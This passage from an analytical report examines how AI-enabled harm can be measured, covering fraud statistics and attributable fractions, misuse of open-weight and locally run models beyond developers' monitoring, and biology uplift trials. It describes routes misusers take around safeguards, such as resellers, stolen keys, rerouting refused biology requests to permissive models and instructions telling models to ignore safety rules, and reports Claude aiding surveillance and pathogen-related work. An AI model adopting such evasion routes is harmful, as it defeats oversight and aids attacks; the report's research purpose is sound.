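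A fairly small number of very large losses can also move the totals. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, an FTC official attributed part of the rise to a sharp increase in people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* reports that about half of the FTC's total came from investment scams. Losses to scams on social media were eight times as high as in 2020, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher than in 2020* (2026). Social media's share of the total must have increased, because total losses rose only fivefold.

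Reporting habits change independently of crime. In the year to March 2025, the ONS survey estimate of fraud rose by 31%, while reports to Action Fraud, then the national reporting service, fell by 4%. The City of London Police replaced that service in December 2025. In the year to June 2026, the fraud reports that UK Finance referred to the national system rose by 79%, mainly because the system's operators engaged more with UK Finance's members. A correlation between those referrals and the progress of AI models would therefore not be evidence that AI had increased fraud.

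The survey doesn't depend on victims reporting fraud, and the timing of the increase it recorded is more suggestive of AI. It recorded about 3.4 million frauds in the year to March 2017 and 3.2 million in the year to March 2024, then 4.2 million a year later. But the latest increase came from bank and credit account fraud, and in the year to March 2025 the victims of 90% of such frauds had had no contact with the offender. AI may have helped criminals steal the card details, perhaps from a company's database. However, better-written scam messages can't explain frauds in which the victim received no messages, and those victims couldn't tell an interviewer whether AI was used.

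### The attributable fraction

Even a perfect count of frauds that involved AI would not be a count of frauds that AI caused, because some of the victims would have believed a message written by a person. The attributable fraction (AF) is the share of recorded cases that would not have happened without AI. Epidemiologists make the same calculation for diseases, for instance to estimate how many cases of lung cancer smoking causes. The formula is

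AF = p(RR − 1)/RR

where p is the share of cases that involve AI and RR is the factor by which AI multiplies an attempt's chance of success.

If 400 of 1,000 successful frauds involved AI, p is 40%. If AI makes an attempt 1.2 times as likely to succeed (RR = 1.2), about 333 of those 400 would have succeeded without it. AI is responsible for the other 67, so the attributable fraction is 6.7%. If RR is 3, about 133 of the 400 would have succeeded anyway, and the attributable fraction is 26.7%. The fraction can never exceed p, however much AI raises an attempt's chance of success.

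In the formula, p is the share of successful frauds that involve AI. Researchers who examine a collection of scam emails learn the share of attempts that involve AI, which is smaller if AI helps attempts succeed, and it is easy to use that share as p by mistake. Suppose AI is involved in 40% of attempts and triples their chance of success. Then it is involved in 67% of successful frauds, and the attributable fraction is 44%. Using 40% as p would give 26.7%.

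The formula also treats the number of attempts as fixed, which is a serious fault when AI makes attempts so cheap. On the fake dating apps that Anthropic described, Claude did the work of a large staff of writers. If AI lets a gang make V times as many attempts as it otherwise would, the share of its AI-assisted frauds that would have happened anyway falls from 1/RR to 1/(V × RR). The formula becomes

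AF = p(1 − 1/(V × RR))

With p at 40% and RR at 1.2, doubling the number of attempts raises the attributable fraction from 6.7% to 23.3%. AI could increase fraud even if it wrote worse messages than people do. If its messages worked half as often but the gang sent ten times as many, the original formula would give −40%, as though AI were preventing fraud, while the corrected formula would give 32%.

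The corrected formula probably overstates the effect of volume, because it assumes that additional attempts are as likely to succeed as earlier ones. Gangs compete for the same victims, and banks respond. UK Finance's figures for unauthorised fraud, where a criminal makes a payment without the account holder's permission, show that losses can fall while attempts rise. Banks stopped £1.68 billion of this fraud in 2025 and failed to stop £703 million. The total value of attempts rose by about 6% over the year, but losses fell by 5%. Some of the cost of additional attempts is spending on fraud prevention, which the loss figures leave out.

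### Ways to isolate AI's effect

In an interrupted time series, researchers extend the trend from before an event and compare it with what happened afterwards. A crude version can be made from the losses reported to the FBI, with the release of ChatGPT as the event. If losses had continued to grow by the same dollar amount each year as between 2020 and 2022, they would have reached about $19.5 billion in 2025. The actual total was $1.4 billion higher, and one could attribute the difference to AI. But if losses had continued to grow by the same percentage each year, they would have reached almost $40 billion, and AI would appear to have prevented nearly $19 billion of fraud.

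Three annual figures, all affected by the pandemic, aren't enough to show which trend to extend. Monthly data would help, but criminals also didn't adopt AI on a single date, since text generators, voice cloning and image generators improved gradually and at different times. An outage at a popular AI service would be a clearer test. If many scammers depend on the service, the number of scam messages should drop within hours and rise again when the service returns.

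Another approach is to compare scams that AI should help a lot with scams that it should help less. The natural place to look is authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending the money. UK Finance's losses from it rose by 19% in 2025, to £576 million, but the individual types moved in opposite directions:

| Type of scam | Losses in 2025 | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|
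| Investment | £221.5 million | +40% |
| Purchase | £118.1 million | +20% |
| Advance fee | £58.4 million | +65% |
| Romance | £39.2 million | +23% |
| Invoice and mandate | £41.3 million | −4% |
| Impersonation of a chief executive | £5.6 million | −53% |

The last row shows that British losses from the impersonation of chief executives fell by half, even though the FBI names this scam as a use for both chatbots and voice cloning. UK Finance credits investment in prevention and customer education, so the fall doesn't show that AI is useless to impostors. It also notes that banks can catch some misdirected payments by checking the recipient's name, but this check does little for someone who believes a fake investment fund is real. Differences in losses between scam types therefore reflect the banks' defences as well as the criminals' tools.

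Comparing changes in growth removes some of this problem. A romance scam requires weeks of conversation, which a chatbot can supply, while a purchase scam may need only a false advertisement. Romance cases rose by 74% between 2022 and 2025 and purchase cases by 50%, but romance cases had also been growing faster before ChatGPT. Relative to purchase cases, they grew by about 6% a year from 2020 to 2022 and about 5% a year from 2022 to 2025. These figures show no sign that chatbots accelerated romance fraud. They are weak evidence against an effect, though, because victims can take years to recognise a romance scam and UK Finance records the loss only when someone confirms the fraud. Many romance scams that used chatbots may not be in the statistics yet.

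Researchers could make a similar comparison between languages. AI should help scammers most in languages that few of them write well, so fraud should have risen faster among, say, Finnish speakers than among English speakers. Akamai, an internet security company, says that attackers are using AI to produce large amounts of multilingual content. To measure the effect, researchers would need comparable victim surveys in several countries and would have to allow for ordinary translation software, which scammers had before chatbots.

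Researchers can also estimate how much scam text AI has written. They train a detector on emails from before ChatGPT, nearly all of which must have come from people or simple templates, and on text they have generated with AI. The old emails show how often the detector wrongly flags human writing. If it flags 5% of human-written emails, 80% of AI-written ones and 30% of a new collection, the true share of AI text in that collection is (30 − 5)/(80 − 5), or about 33%. The estimate becomes unreliable if newer models write in ways the detector hasn't seen, or if criminals edit the text. Even an accurate share measures only attempted scams, so researchers would still need RR. Persuasion experiments could provide an estimate of RR, although the volunteers are not risking their savings.

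Researchers can also use criminal forums to track what sellers charge for phishing kits, translations and cloned voices, and whether buyers complain that the tools don't work. A steep fall in the price of a convincing fake profile would be good evidence that AI has reduced costs. But sellers exaggerate in their advertisements, successful gangs have little reason to discuss their methods, and forums don't record the number of victims.

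The best evidence may be on computers that police seize from scam centres. A centre's files could show which conversations a chatbot handled, how many targets each worker approached and how much each target paid. Researchers could then compare workers who used AI with those who didn't, or the same workers before and after they began using it. They would get estimates of p, RR and V from one source. Raided centres may not be typical, and their managers may have given the chatbot to their best workers, but these are ordinary statistical problems, whereas statistical methods can't recover AI's role from a complaint if the person who filed it never knew AI was involved.

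### How mentions of AI became $6.3 billion of fraud

In July 2026, the Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) estimated the true cost of online crime to Americans in 2025 at $148.2 billion. The federation also said it had measured AI-enabled fraud for the first time, and it presented the result, $6.3 billion, as an addition to the total.

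The federation built its estimate on the FBI's data, apparently by multiplying the FBI's figures by 7.1. Its $148.2 billion total is 7.1 times the FBI's total losses, and its $80.7 billion estimate for cryptocurrency is 7.1 times the FBI's cryptocurrency figure. Multiplying the $893 million in AI-tagged complaints by 7.1 gives $6.3 billion.

The $6.3 billion estimate therefore seems to be the $893 million in losses that the FBI tagged as AI-related, multiplied by a general allowance for unreported crime. This assumes that people fail to report AI-related fraud at the same rate as other crime, and that each tagged complaint really involved AI. The FBI applies the tag in addition to a crime type, so the $893 million is already included in the $20.9 billion, and the $6.3 billion is already included in the $148.2 billion.

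The wording became more confident, although no one had examined the scams more closely. The FBI defines the tag as a reference to AI, but elsewhere in its report it writes of "scams involving AI" and losses "with a likely AI-nexus". The federation's announcement called the same complaints "AI-enabled fraud". The only information about AI in the $6.3 billion is that 22,364 complaints mentioned it.

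City AM made a similar leap with British data. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* reports that two-thirds of authorised payment frauds began online and treats this as a reflection of scammers using AI. UK Finance's figure includes any fraud that began online, such as a false advertisement for a second-hand car. The share has also been falling, from 78% of cases in 2022 to 66% in 2025. If it did reflect the use of AI, scammers would be using less of it. (Part of the fall comes from a rise in cases whose origin nobody could determine, from 1% to 11%.)

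Security companies also publish their own counts, which can be misread in further ways. Akamai says its detections of online scams nearly doubled, from about 3.2 million to 6.4 million, and overtook traditional phishing in the first quarter of 2026. It presents the increase alongside claims that AI makes fraud faster and cheaper, but the count doesn't separate scams that used AI from those that didn't. Detections also depend on how many customers a company protects and how good its filters are. Akamai also found that the average phishing attack lasted 22 days in the second quarter of 2026, down from 48.3 days two quarters earlier. It attributes the drop to attackers moving to new domains faster, but defenders taking sites down sooner would produce the same figure.

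UK Finance published its report in partnership with BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud-detection technology. In their foreword, the two companies say that criminals use AI to refine their attacks, and report a 62% rise in scam attempts across nine British financial institutions in 2025. UK Finance's own count of authorised payment frauds rose by 7%. The figures could both be right, since the first covers attempts and the second covers successful frauds, but the companies have a commercial interest in the larger one. A statement in UK Finance's press release goes further and says that criminals are exploiting advances like AI to "drive a surge in authorised fraud". The report's statistics show the surge, but they don't show whether AI caused it.

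Projections also depend on an assumed growth rate. If the FBI's total keeps growing at its average annual rate from 2022 to 2025, it will reach about $33 billion in 2027. If it grows by the same dollar amount each year, it will reach about $28 billion. Publishing either figure as the future cost of AI fraud attributes every romance scam and stolen card in the total to AI, including kinds of fraud that were already common in 2001.

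### How measurable the harm is

The FBI's loss figures show how wide the uncertainty is. Suppose the tag identifies every fraud that involved AI, and AI changes how often frauds succeed but not how much each victim loses. AI would then be responsible for about $149 million of the $20.9 billion if RR is 1.2, and about $596 million if RR is 3. If AI was instead involved in 40% of losses, as in the worked example, the results are $1.4 billion and $5.6 billion.

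The highest of these estimates is 37 times the lowest, even before accounting for additional attempts or victims who never complained. Most of the range comes from p, which victims can't provide. The 40% is only an illustration, and 10% or 80% would also be consistent with the official series.

Fraud itself can be measured roughly. The ONS can detect an 11% rise in a year, and UK Finance can identify which scams are growing. These statistics are a good reason to test whether a model helps with investment scams before testing whether it helps with cheque fraud, which cost British banks and their customers £4.1 million in 2025. But evaluators couldn't use the next year's statistics to check their prediction. If a model added half a billion dollars to American fraud losses, it would account for about an eighth of one year's increase, and nobody could separate that from the effects of cryptocurrency,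 scam centres and a new complaint form.

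## Misuse of open-weight and locally run models, which few observers can see

Crime statistics don't distinguish fraud committed with a downloaded model from other fraud, and developers' misuse reports don't include it. This makes a fall in the number of misusers a company detects harder to interpret, because the company may have stopped them or they may have moved to models it can't monitor.

### Who can see what

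When someone uses a model through an account with its developer, the developer receives every request and generates every answer. It can filter the text, store it, link it to payment details and ban the account.

A reseller buys access to a model and passes on its customers' requests. The developer still receives the text, but under the reseller's accounts, so many customers can look like one. Anthropic found a relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer had Claude draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. People who use stolen access keys are also hard to identify because their activity appears under the key owner's name. One French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen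 keys.

Resellers can also expose people who never meant to use Claude. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, thought it was using Moonshot's own model, Kimi, to analyse surveillance footage of a single person. In another case, a criminal group claimed to sell cheap access to Claude but sent the requests to a different model. Offenders can therefore be wrong about which model they used.

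Under a zero-data-retention contract, a provider agrees not to keep requests and answers after processing them. Businesses with confidential data have good reasons to want this. Filters may still check each request as it arrives, but investigators can't go back and review what a user did over several weeks. This is a serious limitation because, as Anthropic points out, sophisticated misuse often looks harmless out of context.

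Once a person has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer does not see how they use it. If they run it on a rented server, the hosting company knows who pays and may be able to inspect the traffic. If they run it on their own machine, usually nobody else is observing.

| How someone reaches the model | What its developer can see | Who else may see something |
|---|---|---|
| Account with the developer | Requests, answers and account details | Usually nobody |
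| Reseller | Requests and answers, under the reseller's accounts | The reseller |
| Zero-data-retention contract | Requests as they arrive, with no stored record of their content | Any company that passes the requests on |
| Open-weight model on a rented server | Nothing | The hosting company |
| Open-weight model on their own machine | Nothing | Police who seize the machine, or anyone who finds it exposed on the internet |

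### Misuse that continued out of sight

Most criminals seem to stay with commercial models despite the monitoring. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), from the research arm of a security company, describes three ways attackers get models. The most common is to abuse commercial services through ordinary or stolen accounts. Some attackers buy access to tools built for criminals, such as WormGPT, but this market shrank as buyers found the tools weak. Others run open-weight models themselves, which Check Point calls "more aspirational than practical". Attackers who tried this complained of mistakes and expensive hardware, and most went back to commercial tools.

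Check Point also analysed the internal communications of The Gentlemen, a ransomware group with more than 330 published victims by May 2026. Its members preferred Chinese commercial tools such as DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen because they found them less restrictive. They discussed running a local model on stolen data but admitted they didn't know how. But one member recommended a version of Qwen with its restrictions removed, which sounds like a modified open-weight model. The routes may therefore overlap more than Check Point's classification suggests. The operators of Chinese services could presumably read their users' requests too, but none of the misuse reports described earlier came from them.

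Check Point's ranking of the routes may be partly circular. In most of the AI-run intrusions and AI-built malware it documented, the attackers' own mistakes or the AI provider's monitoring revealed the AI's role. Providers can only find misuse on their own services, so commercial models would look dominant even if many attackers used something else. But The Gentlemen's messages and the complaints on criminal forums, which don't depend on providers, also suggest that local models were a poor substitute. The ranking is probably right for ordinary cybercriminals in early 2026, though nobody can put a reliable percentage on it.

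According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), more capable attackers combine commercial models with open or uncensored ones, which they use for output that commercial providers restrict. Several of the cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 also involved more than one model.

The consultant in Mali used Claude to design and write surveillance software, but the finished platform runs on its owner's hardware with local models. One component generates an intelligence dossier on any phone number. Anthropic's ban interrupted the engineering work but had no effect on the deployed platform, so the number of conversations with Claude doesn't show how many people are now under surveillance. Likewise, a Chinese defence researcher used Claude to build targeting software and connected it to a self-hosted model on an internal network, where Anthropic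 couldn't monitor its use.

The chikungunya case is the clearest example of misuse moving to other models. The grant application that Anthropic's filter blocked would normally have gone through a platform that served dozens of life scientists and used a zero-data-retention service. The platform's developers also used Claude through ordinary accounts and resellers, so investigators had some records to read. The developers had built a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days and then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models. In Anthropic's logs, that change would look like a fall in worrying biology requests.

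Another researcher, studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, kept using Claude, but Anthropic's filters limited the work to the company's weakest models. Anthropic judged that these models gave mainly clerical help, and much less of it than a stronger model would have. Safeguards can therefore reduce uplift even when the user continues the work.

In each of these cases, Anthropic learned about the other models because some of the work took place on Claude. It would have had no reason to investigate someone who used only local models.

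### Fewer detections without less misuse

Suppose 1,000 people misuse AI models in a year. Of these, 700 use hosted services, and the companies running those services detect half of them, or 350. The companies then introduce stricter safeguards, and 300 of the hosted misusers switch to models on their own machines. The companies detect half of the remaining 400, or 200. Detections have fallen by 43%, although the number of people misusing AI hasn't changed.

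The number of detections is N × h × d, where N is the number of misusers, h is the share who use hosted services and d is the share of those whom the companies detect. The companies observe only the product, so the same fall could have several causes:

| What happened | All misusers | On hosted services | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1,000 | 700 | 350 |
| 300 people switch to local models | 1,000 | 400 | 200 |
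| 300 people give up | 700 | 400 | 200 |
| 300 people switch and 500 new misusers start with local models | 1,500 | 400 | 200 |

A company that announced a 43% fall would be accurate in all three cases, even if misuse had risen by half. Its detection rate could also change. If it caught 350 of the remaining 400, the published total would stay the same.

Displacement can still reduce harm if local models are less useful. Suppose a misuser causes ten units of harm with a hosted model and six with a local one. When 300 people switch, total harm falls by 14%, from 8,800 units to 7,600. The safeguards reduce harm in this example, but by much less than the fall in detections suggests.

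Companies can track people who move between hosted services if they share information. Anthropic found a Kenyan influence operation after OpenAI passed on a tip about offenders who had returned to OpenAI's platform. Companies could also compare their lists of detected misusers to estimate how many they had all missed, using capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish. If two companies independently detected 100 and 80 people, and 20 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 100 × 80/20, or 400 people. But this estimate would exclude anyone who used only a local model, because neither company could have detected them.

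### Substitutes for logs

Researchers studying local use have to look for traces outside the developers' logs. Some malware calls a language model while running on the victim's computer, for example to generate new commands, and analysts can find those calls in the code. But Check Point Research says AI is more often used to help write the malware, and the finished program contains no AI, so it behaves like any other malware.

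Analysts can miss AI's role in creating malware, as they initially did with VoidLink, a sophisticated attack framework for Linux systems. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), the company's researchers first attributed VoidLink to a team working for months. Files that the developer accidentally exposed then revealed that one person had directed a commercial AI coding tool, which produced more than 88,000 lines of code in under a week. Check Point now recommends assuming that AI may have helped with any new malware. This is sensible for defenders, but it doesn't help determine how many cases involve AI.

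Internet scans can find model servers directly. For *Silent Brothers*, researchers at the security company SentinelLABS worked with Censys, which maps internet-connected devices, to look for computers running Ollama, a free program for running language models. Over 293 days they found 175,108 hosts in 130 countries, and a persistent core of 23,000 generated most of the activity. At least 201 hosts, or about one in 870, used standard instructions telling the model to ignore safety restrictions. The researchers treat this figure as a lower bound because they could read only the instructions that servers revealed.

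The scan's count isn't a lower bound on misuse. Some people remove restrictions to write fiction or test security, and outsiders can use an exposed server without its owner's knowledge. The scan also misses the most typical private users, including criminals, because Ollama by default accepts connections only from its own machine. Even the number of exposed servers depends heavily on the method. Censys' *Ollama Drama* reports 10,600 high-confidence instances, while SentinelLABS's total accumulated over months and includes hosts seen only once, which make up 36% of it.

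Sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face, publish download counts, including for versions that users have modified to refuse fewer requests. A sudden rise in downloads would be a useful warning that interest is growing. But the counts don't distinguish a download by a curious student from one by an automated system or a gang that goes on to use the model every day. They also exclude copies that people share elsewhere.

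Criminal forums provide better evidence of intent. In the first two months of 2026, Check Point Research found people of all skill levels exploring self-hosted models to avoid moderation and bans. These users complained that the models performed badly and estimated that a good setup would cost $5,000 to $50,000. One seller of hacking tools concluded that running a model locally was "more of a burden than something productive". Tests by the developers of RAPTOR, a legitimate security research tool, similarly found commercial models reliable at writing exploit code and local ones "often broken". But Check Point warns that more capable attackers leave far fewer traces on open forums. Forum studies could therefore miss people who self-host successfully.

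For sexual images of children, investigators can start from the images themselves. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and works to remove it, reports on images that its analysts identify as AI-generated. This approach catches images from privately run generators as well as hosted ones. But the analysts can assess only what someone has posted or reported, so they miss images that offenders keep to themselves or exchange in closed groups. As generators improve, analysts may also mistake more AI images for photographs. A rise in the count could come from more abuse, wider sharing or better searching. Analysts can rarely tell from an image which model produced it.

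These methods fail for different reasons, so a finding is more credible when several of them support it. So far, their only shared findings are that local misuse exists and that many cybercriminals have found local models frustrating. None provides an estimate of h, the share of misusers on hosted services. Police who examine seized scam-centre computers could estimate h for fraud by also recording which models they find.

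### How far open-weight models lag behind

Criminals may rely more on their own models as those models improve. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The lag was six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

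The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from attacks on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this comparison weaker evidence because it used fewer tests. On the corporate network, another leading open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did worse than a seven-month-old Claude model that wasn't among the best at cyber tasks even when it was released. The estimate therefore describes the best open model, and others may be further behind.

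AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate the open models, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results don't measure success against a well-protected company, and they don't apply to biology or fraud.

The lag may not stay at four to seven months. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had recorded. If the lag held, open models would match them between August and November. AISI cautions that its results don't predict this, and a later joint test with its American counterpart gives some reason to doubt it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in that test but remained far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards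 didn't block any of those tasks.

Open-weight models trail hosted ones by a few months, which is less time than a misuse report can take to publish. Anthropic's September report covers activity going back to December 2025. By the time the public could read about the oldest cases, GLM-5.2 roughly matched that December's strongest Claude model on AISI's cyber tests, so other attackers could try similar work without Anthropic seeing it. Reports of hosted cyber misuse are therefore also a rough forecast of what people may soon be able to do unobserved. A method's later disappearance from the logs is weak evidence that attackers have abandoned it.

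Most people who run models at home are probably further behind than AISI's estimate suggests. SentinelLABS found that exposed servers mostly ran models small enough for ordinary hardware, most often with 8 to 14 billion parameters. But a criminal can rent a larger machine, and AISI found that on tasks both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. The forum complaints from January and February may already be out of date. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), which draws on the company's own casework, says that frontier and open-weight models are now good enough for people to delegate engineering work to them.

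Fraudsters have less need for the newest model. The dating studio, for example, used a small model to suggest replies for its human workers. If people with easy tasks move to local models first, those who remain on hosted services will look more dangerous on average, even if no individual has changed.

Low-risk attackers switching to local models could have contributed to the rise in the share of riskier accounts among the 832 that Anthropic banned. For this to explain the whole rise, about three in five low-risk attackers would have had to leave within six months. That seems unlikely, because Check Point found that most attackers who tried local models came back. Switching was therefore probably a minor cause at most, though it could become a larger one as open models improve.

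## Controlled experiments on how much AI helps an attacker

An experiment can come much closer to showing what an offender would have managed without AI, because the researchers decide who gets it. A developer's logs or a victim's complaint can't show this.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attacker they are worried about, usually novices, and randomly split them into two groups. One group may use only the internet, and the other may also use AI. Everyone attempts the same proxy task, and scorers who don't know which group produced which work decide who succeeded. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in talent and motivation, so a difference in their results must come from either access to AI or chance.

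Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define uplift as a ratio:

U = (performance with AI)/(performance without AI)

If 10% of the internet group and 20% of the AI group succeed, U is 2. They also recommend a third condition, in which the model does the task alone. Without it, evaluators can't tell whether a good result from the AI group is just the model's answer copied out by a person.

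When nobody in the internet group succeeds, the denominator is zero and U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues call this a "novel-capability flag", and a novel harm would show up this way in an experiment. But a small group can also have no successes by chance. By the calculation used earlier for years without a catastrophe, no successes among 76 people would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. A trial could therefore raise the flag for something a few novices could already do without AI.

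### The 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The study took place in the summer of 2025 with 153 people from around Boston who had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI, and an independent statistician then assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group.

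The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave them objectives but no instructions, and participants had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Device and network filters blocked the internet group from using AI. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed the groups' work together before anyone scored it.

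Three of the five tasks made up the "core sequence": growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. The virus is harmless and can't replicate by itself. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the success rates as percentages, which readers can use to calculate how many people succeeded.

| Task | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
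|---|---|---|
| Using a pipette accurately (warm-up) | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) |
| Growing human cells (core) | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) |
| Producing the virus (core) | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |

The last row is the main outcome, chosen before the trial began, and it showed no benefit from AI. None of the differences on individual tasks was statistically significant either, although cell growing came close (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded at that task about six days earlier. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 51 of 64 succeeded with AI and 40 of 64 without it, a significant difference. But AI may have affected who stayed, so leaving out those who dropped out weakens the protection that random assignment gives.

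Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps follow one another. Anyone who reaches the fifth step has completed the first four, so a single early advantage can also raise the completion rate on later steps.

They also fitted a statistical model that pooled the tasks and allowed for differences in individual skill. From it, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis post hoc, once they knew that few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main result. A reasonable reading is that AI probably helped a little.

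Five people completed the core sequence without AI, so some novices could already do this work with a search engine and YouTube. On this proxy task, AI could only have amplified an existing ability.

### What nine successes cannot exclude

Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core sequence. One more success in the AI group would have made the two groups' completion rates practically equal, and two more would have put the AI group ahead.

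The 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62. (The interval for a typical task also ends at 2.62, but it measures something different.) Given the internet group's success rate of 6.6%, this range corresponds to between about one and about 13 successes among the 77 AI users. The result is therefore consistent with AI more than doubling a novice's chances of success or cutting them by three quarters.

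Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed, far more than did, and specialists had also forecast higher rates. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds (nine or ten successes with AI). By the standard formula, a trial with a one-sided test like theirs would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

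The trial does exclude very large effects. Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to plan for the smallest effect that would worry them, giving a fivefold increase as an example. A fivefold increase would have produced about 25 successes in the AI group, which had four. "No significant difference" here means something like "the AI group was probably less than about 2.6 times as likely to succeed". Whether a doubling would be dangerous depends on how many people try, which a trial can't estimate.

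### Poor advice or a lack of practical skill

One explanation for the weak result is that the work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing, such as how to recognise healthy cells by eye. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a picture of a struggling cell culture might have been useful.

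The chat transcripts suggest another explanation: the models were often wrong. They gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they frequently supplied incorrect sequences and named the wrong materials for assembling DNA. AI users sent in their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but asked for the correct ones about as often.

Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and Sanders later analysed the transcripts for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, they found that the models often gave incorrect advice, which suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

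If bad advice caused more of the failures than a lack of manual skill did, the trial's reassuring result may already be out of date, because a developer can correct a model's mistakes about DNA sequences in its next release. Manual skills are harder to teach through a chat window. The transcripts don't show how many of these people would have succeeded with good advice, so they can't settle which explanation matters more, but a repeat of the trial with newer models could.

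### Much larger gains on a screen

Researchers at SecureBio and the data company Scale AI found a far bigger effect when novices worked only on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models were of about the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

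The 4.16 figure is apparently a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures), because its reported interval, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4, from about 5% to over 17%, which is still a large effect. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work, the average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the novices may have had more.

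The study is less rigorous than the laboratory trial. Ten people without a scientific background did the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between AI and no AI in a fixed order. Many of the results therefore depend on a few individuals. The researchers randomly assigned the other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, to do a coding task with or without AI. Still, the AI users did better on seven of the eight benchmarks, and neither chance nor ordering seems likely to explain such a wide gap.

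The exception was a virology design problem, on which the internet group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. The researchers had given everyone the published paper behind the problem, and they suspect this removed most of AI's advantage because nobody had to find the paper. If they are right, much of the uplift in on-screen tasks may come from finding the right source quickly. This result is shaky, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

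A third study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), tested whether ChatGPT helped people make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Its ten participants, all employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, were too few to settle the question. Three of the five people with ChatGPT finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After second attempts, four people with ChatGPT and three without it had finished, and a chemical test confirmed the product for three with ChatGPT and two without it.

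Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which presumably narrowed the gap. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that their pilot lacked statistical power, and argue that such studies should describe how people use AI instead of testing for significance. Some of their observations were informative. For example, an earlier version of ChatGPT with video and voice kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. But a developer who needs to know how large the uplift is still needs a count of successes.

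### Why the bench and the screen disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from expressing the gains as a ratio, U. AI raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points in on-screen tests and raised success at growing cells in the laboratory by 13.5 points. The first gain appears as a tripling because so few novices answered correctly unaided, but the second multiplies success by only 1.25 because 55% of people already succeeded without AI. From that baseline, U can't exceed 1.8 even if everyone succeeds with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio because it allows comparisons between different tasks, but here it makes two similar gains look very different. Researchers should report the success rates beside it.

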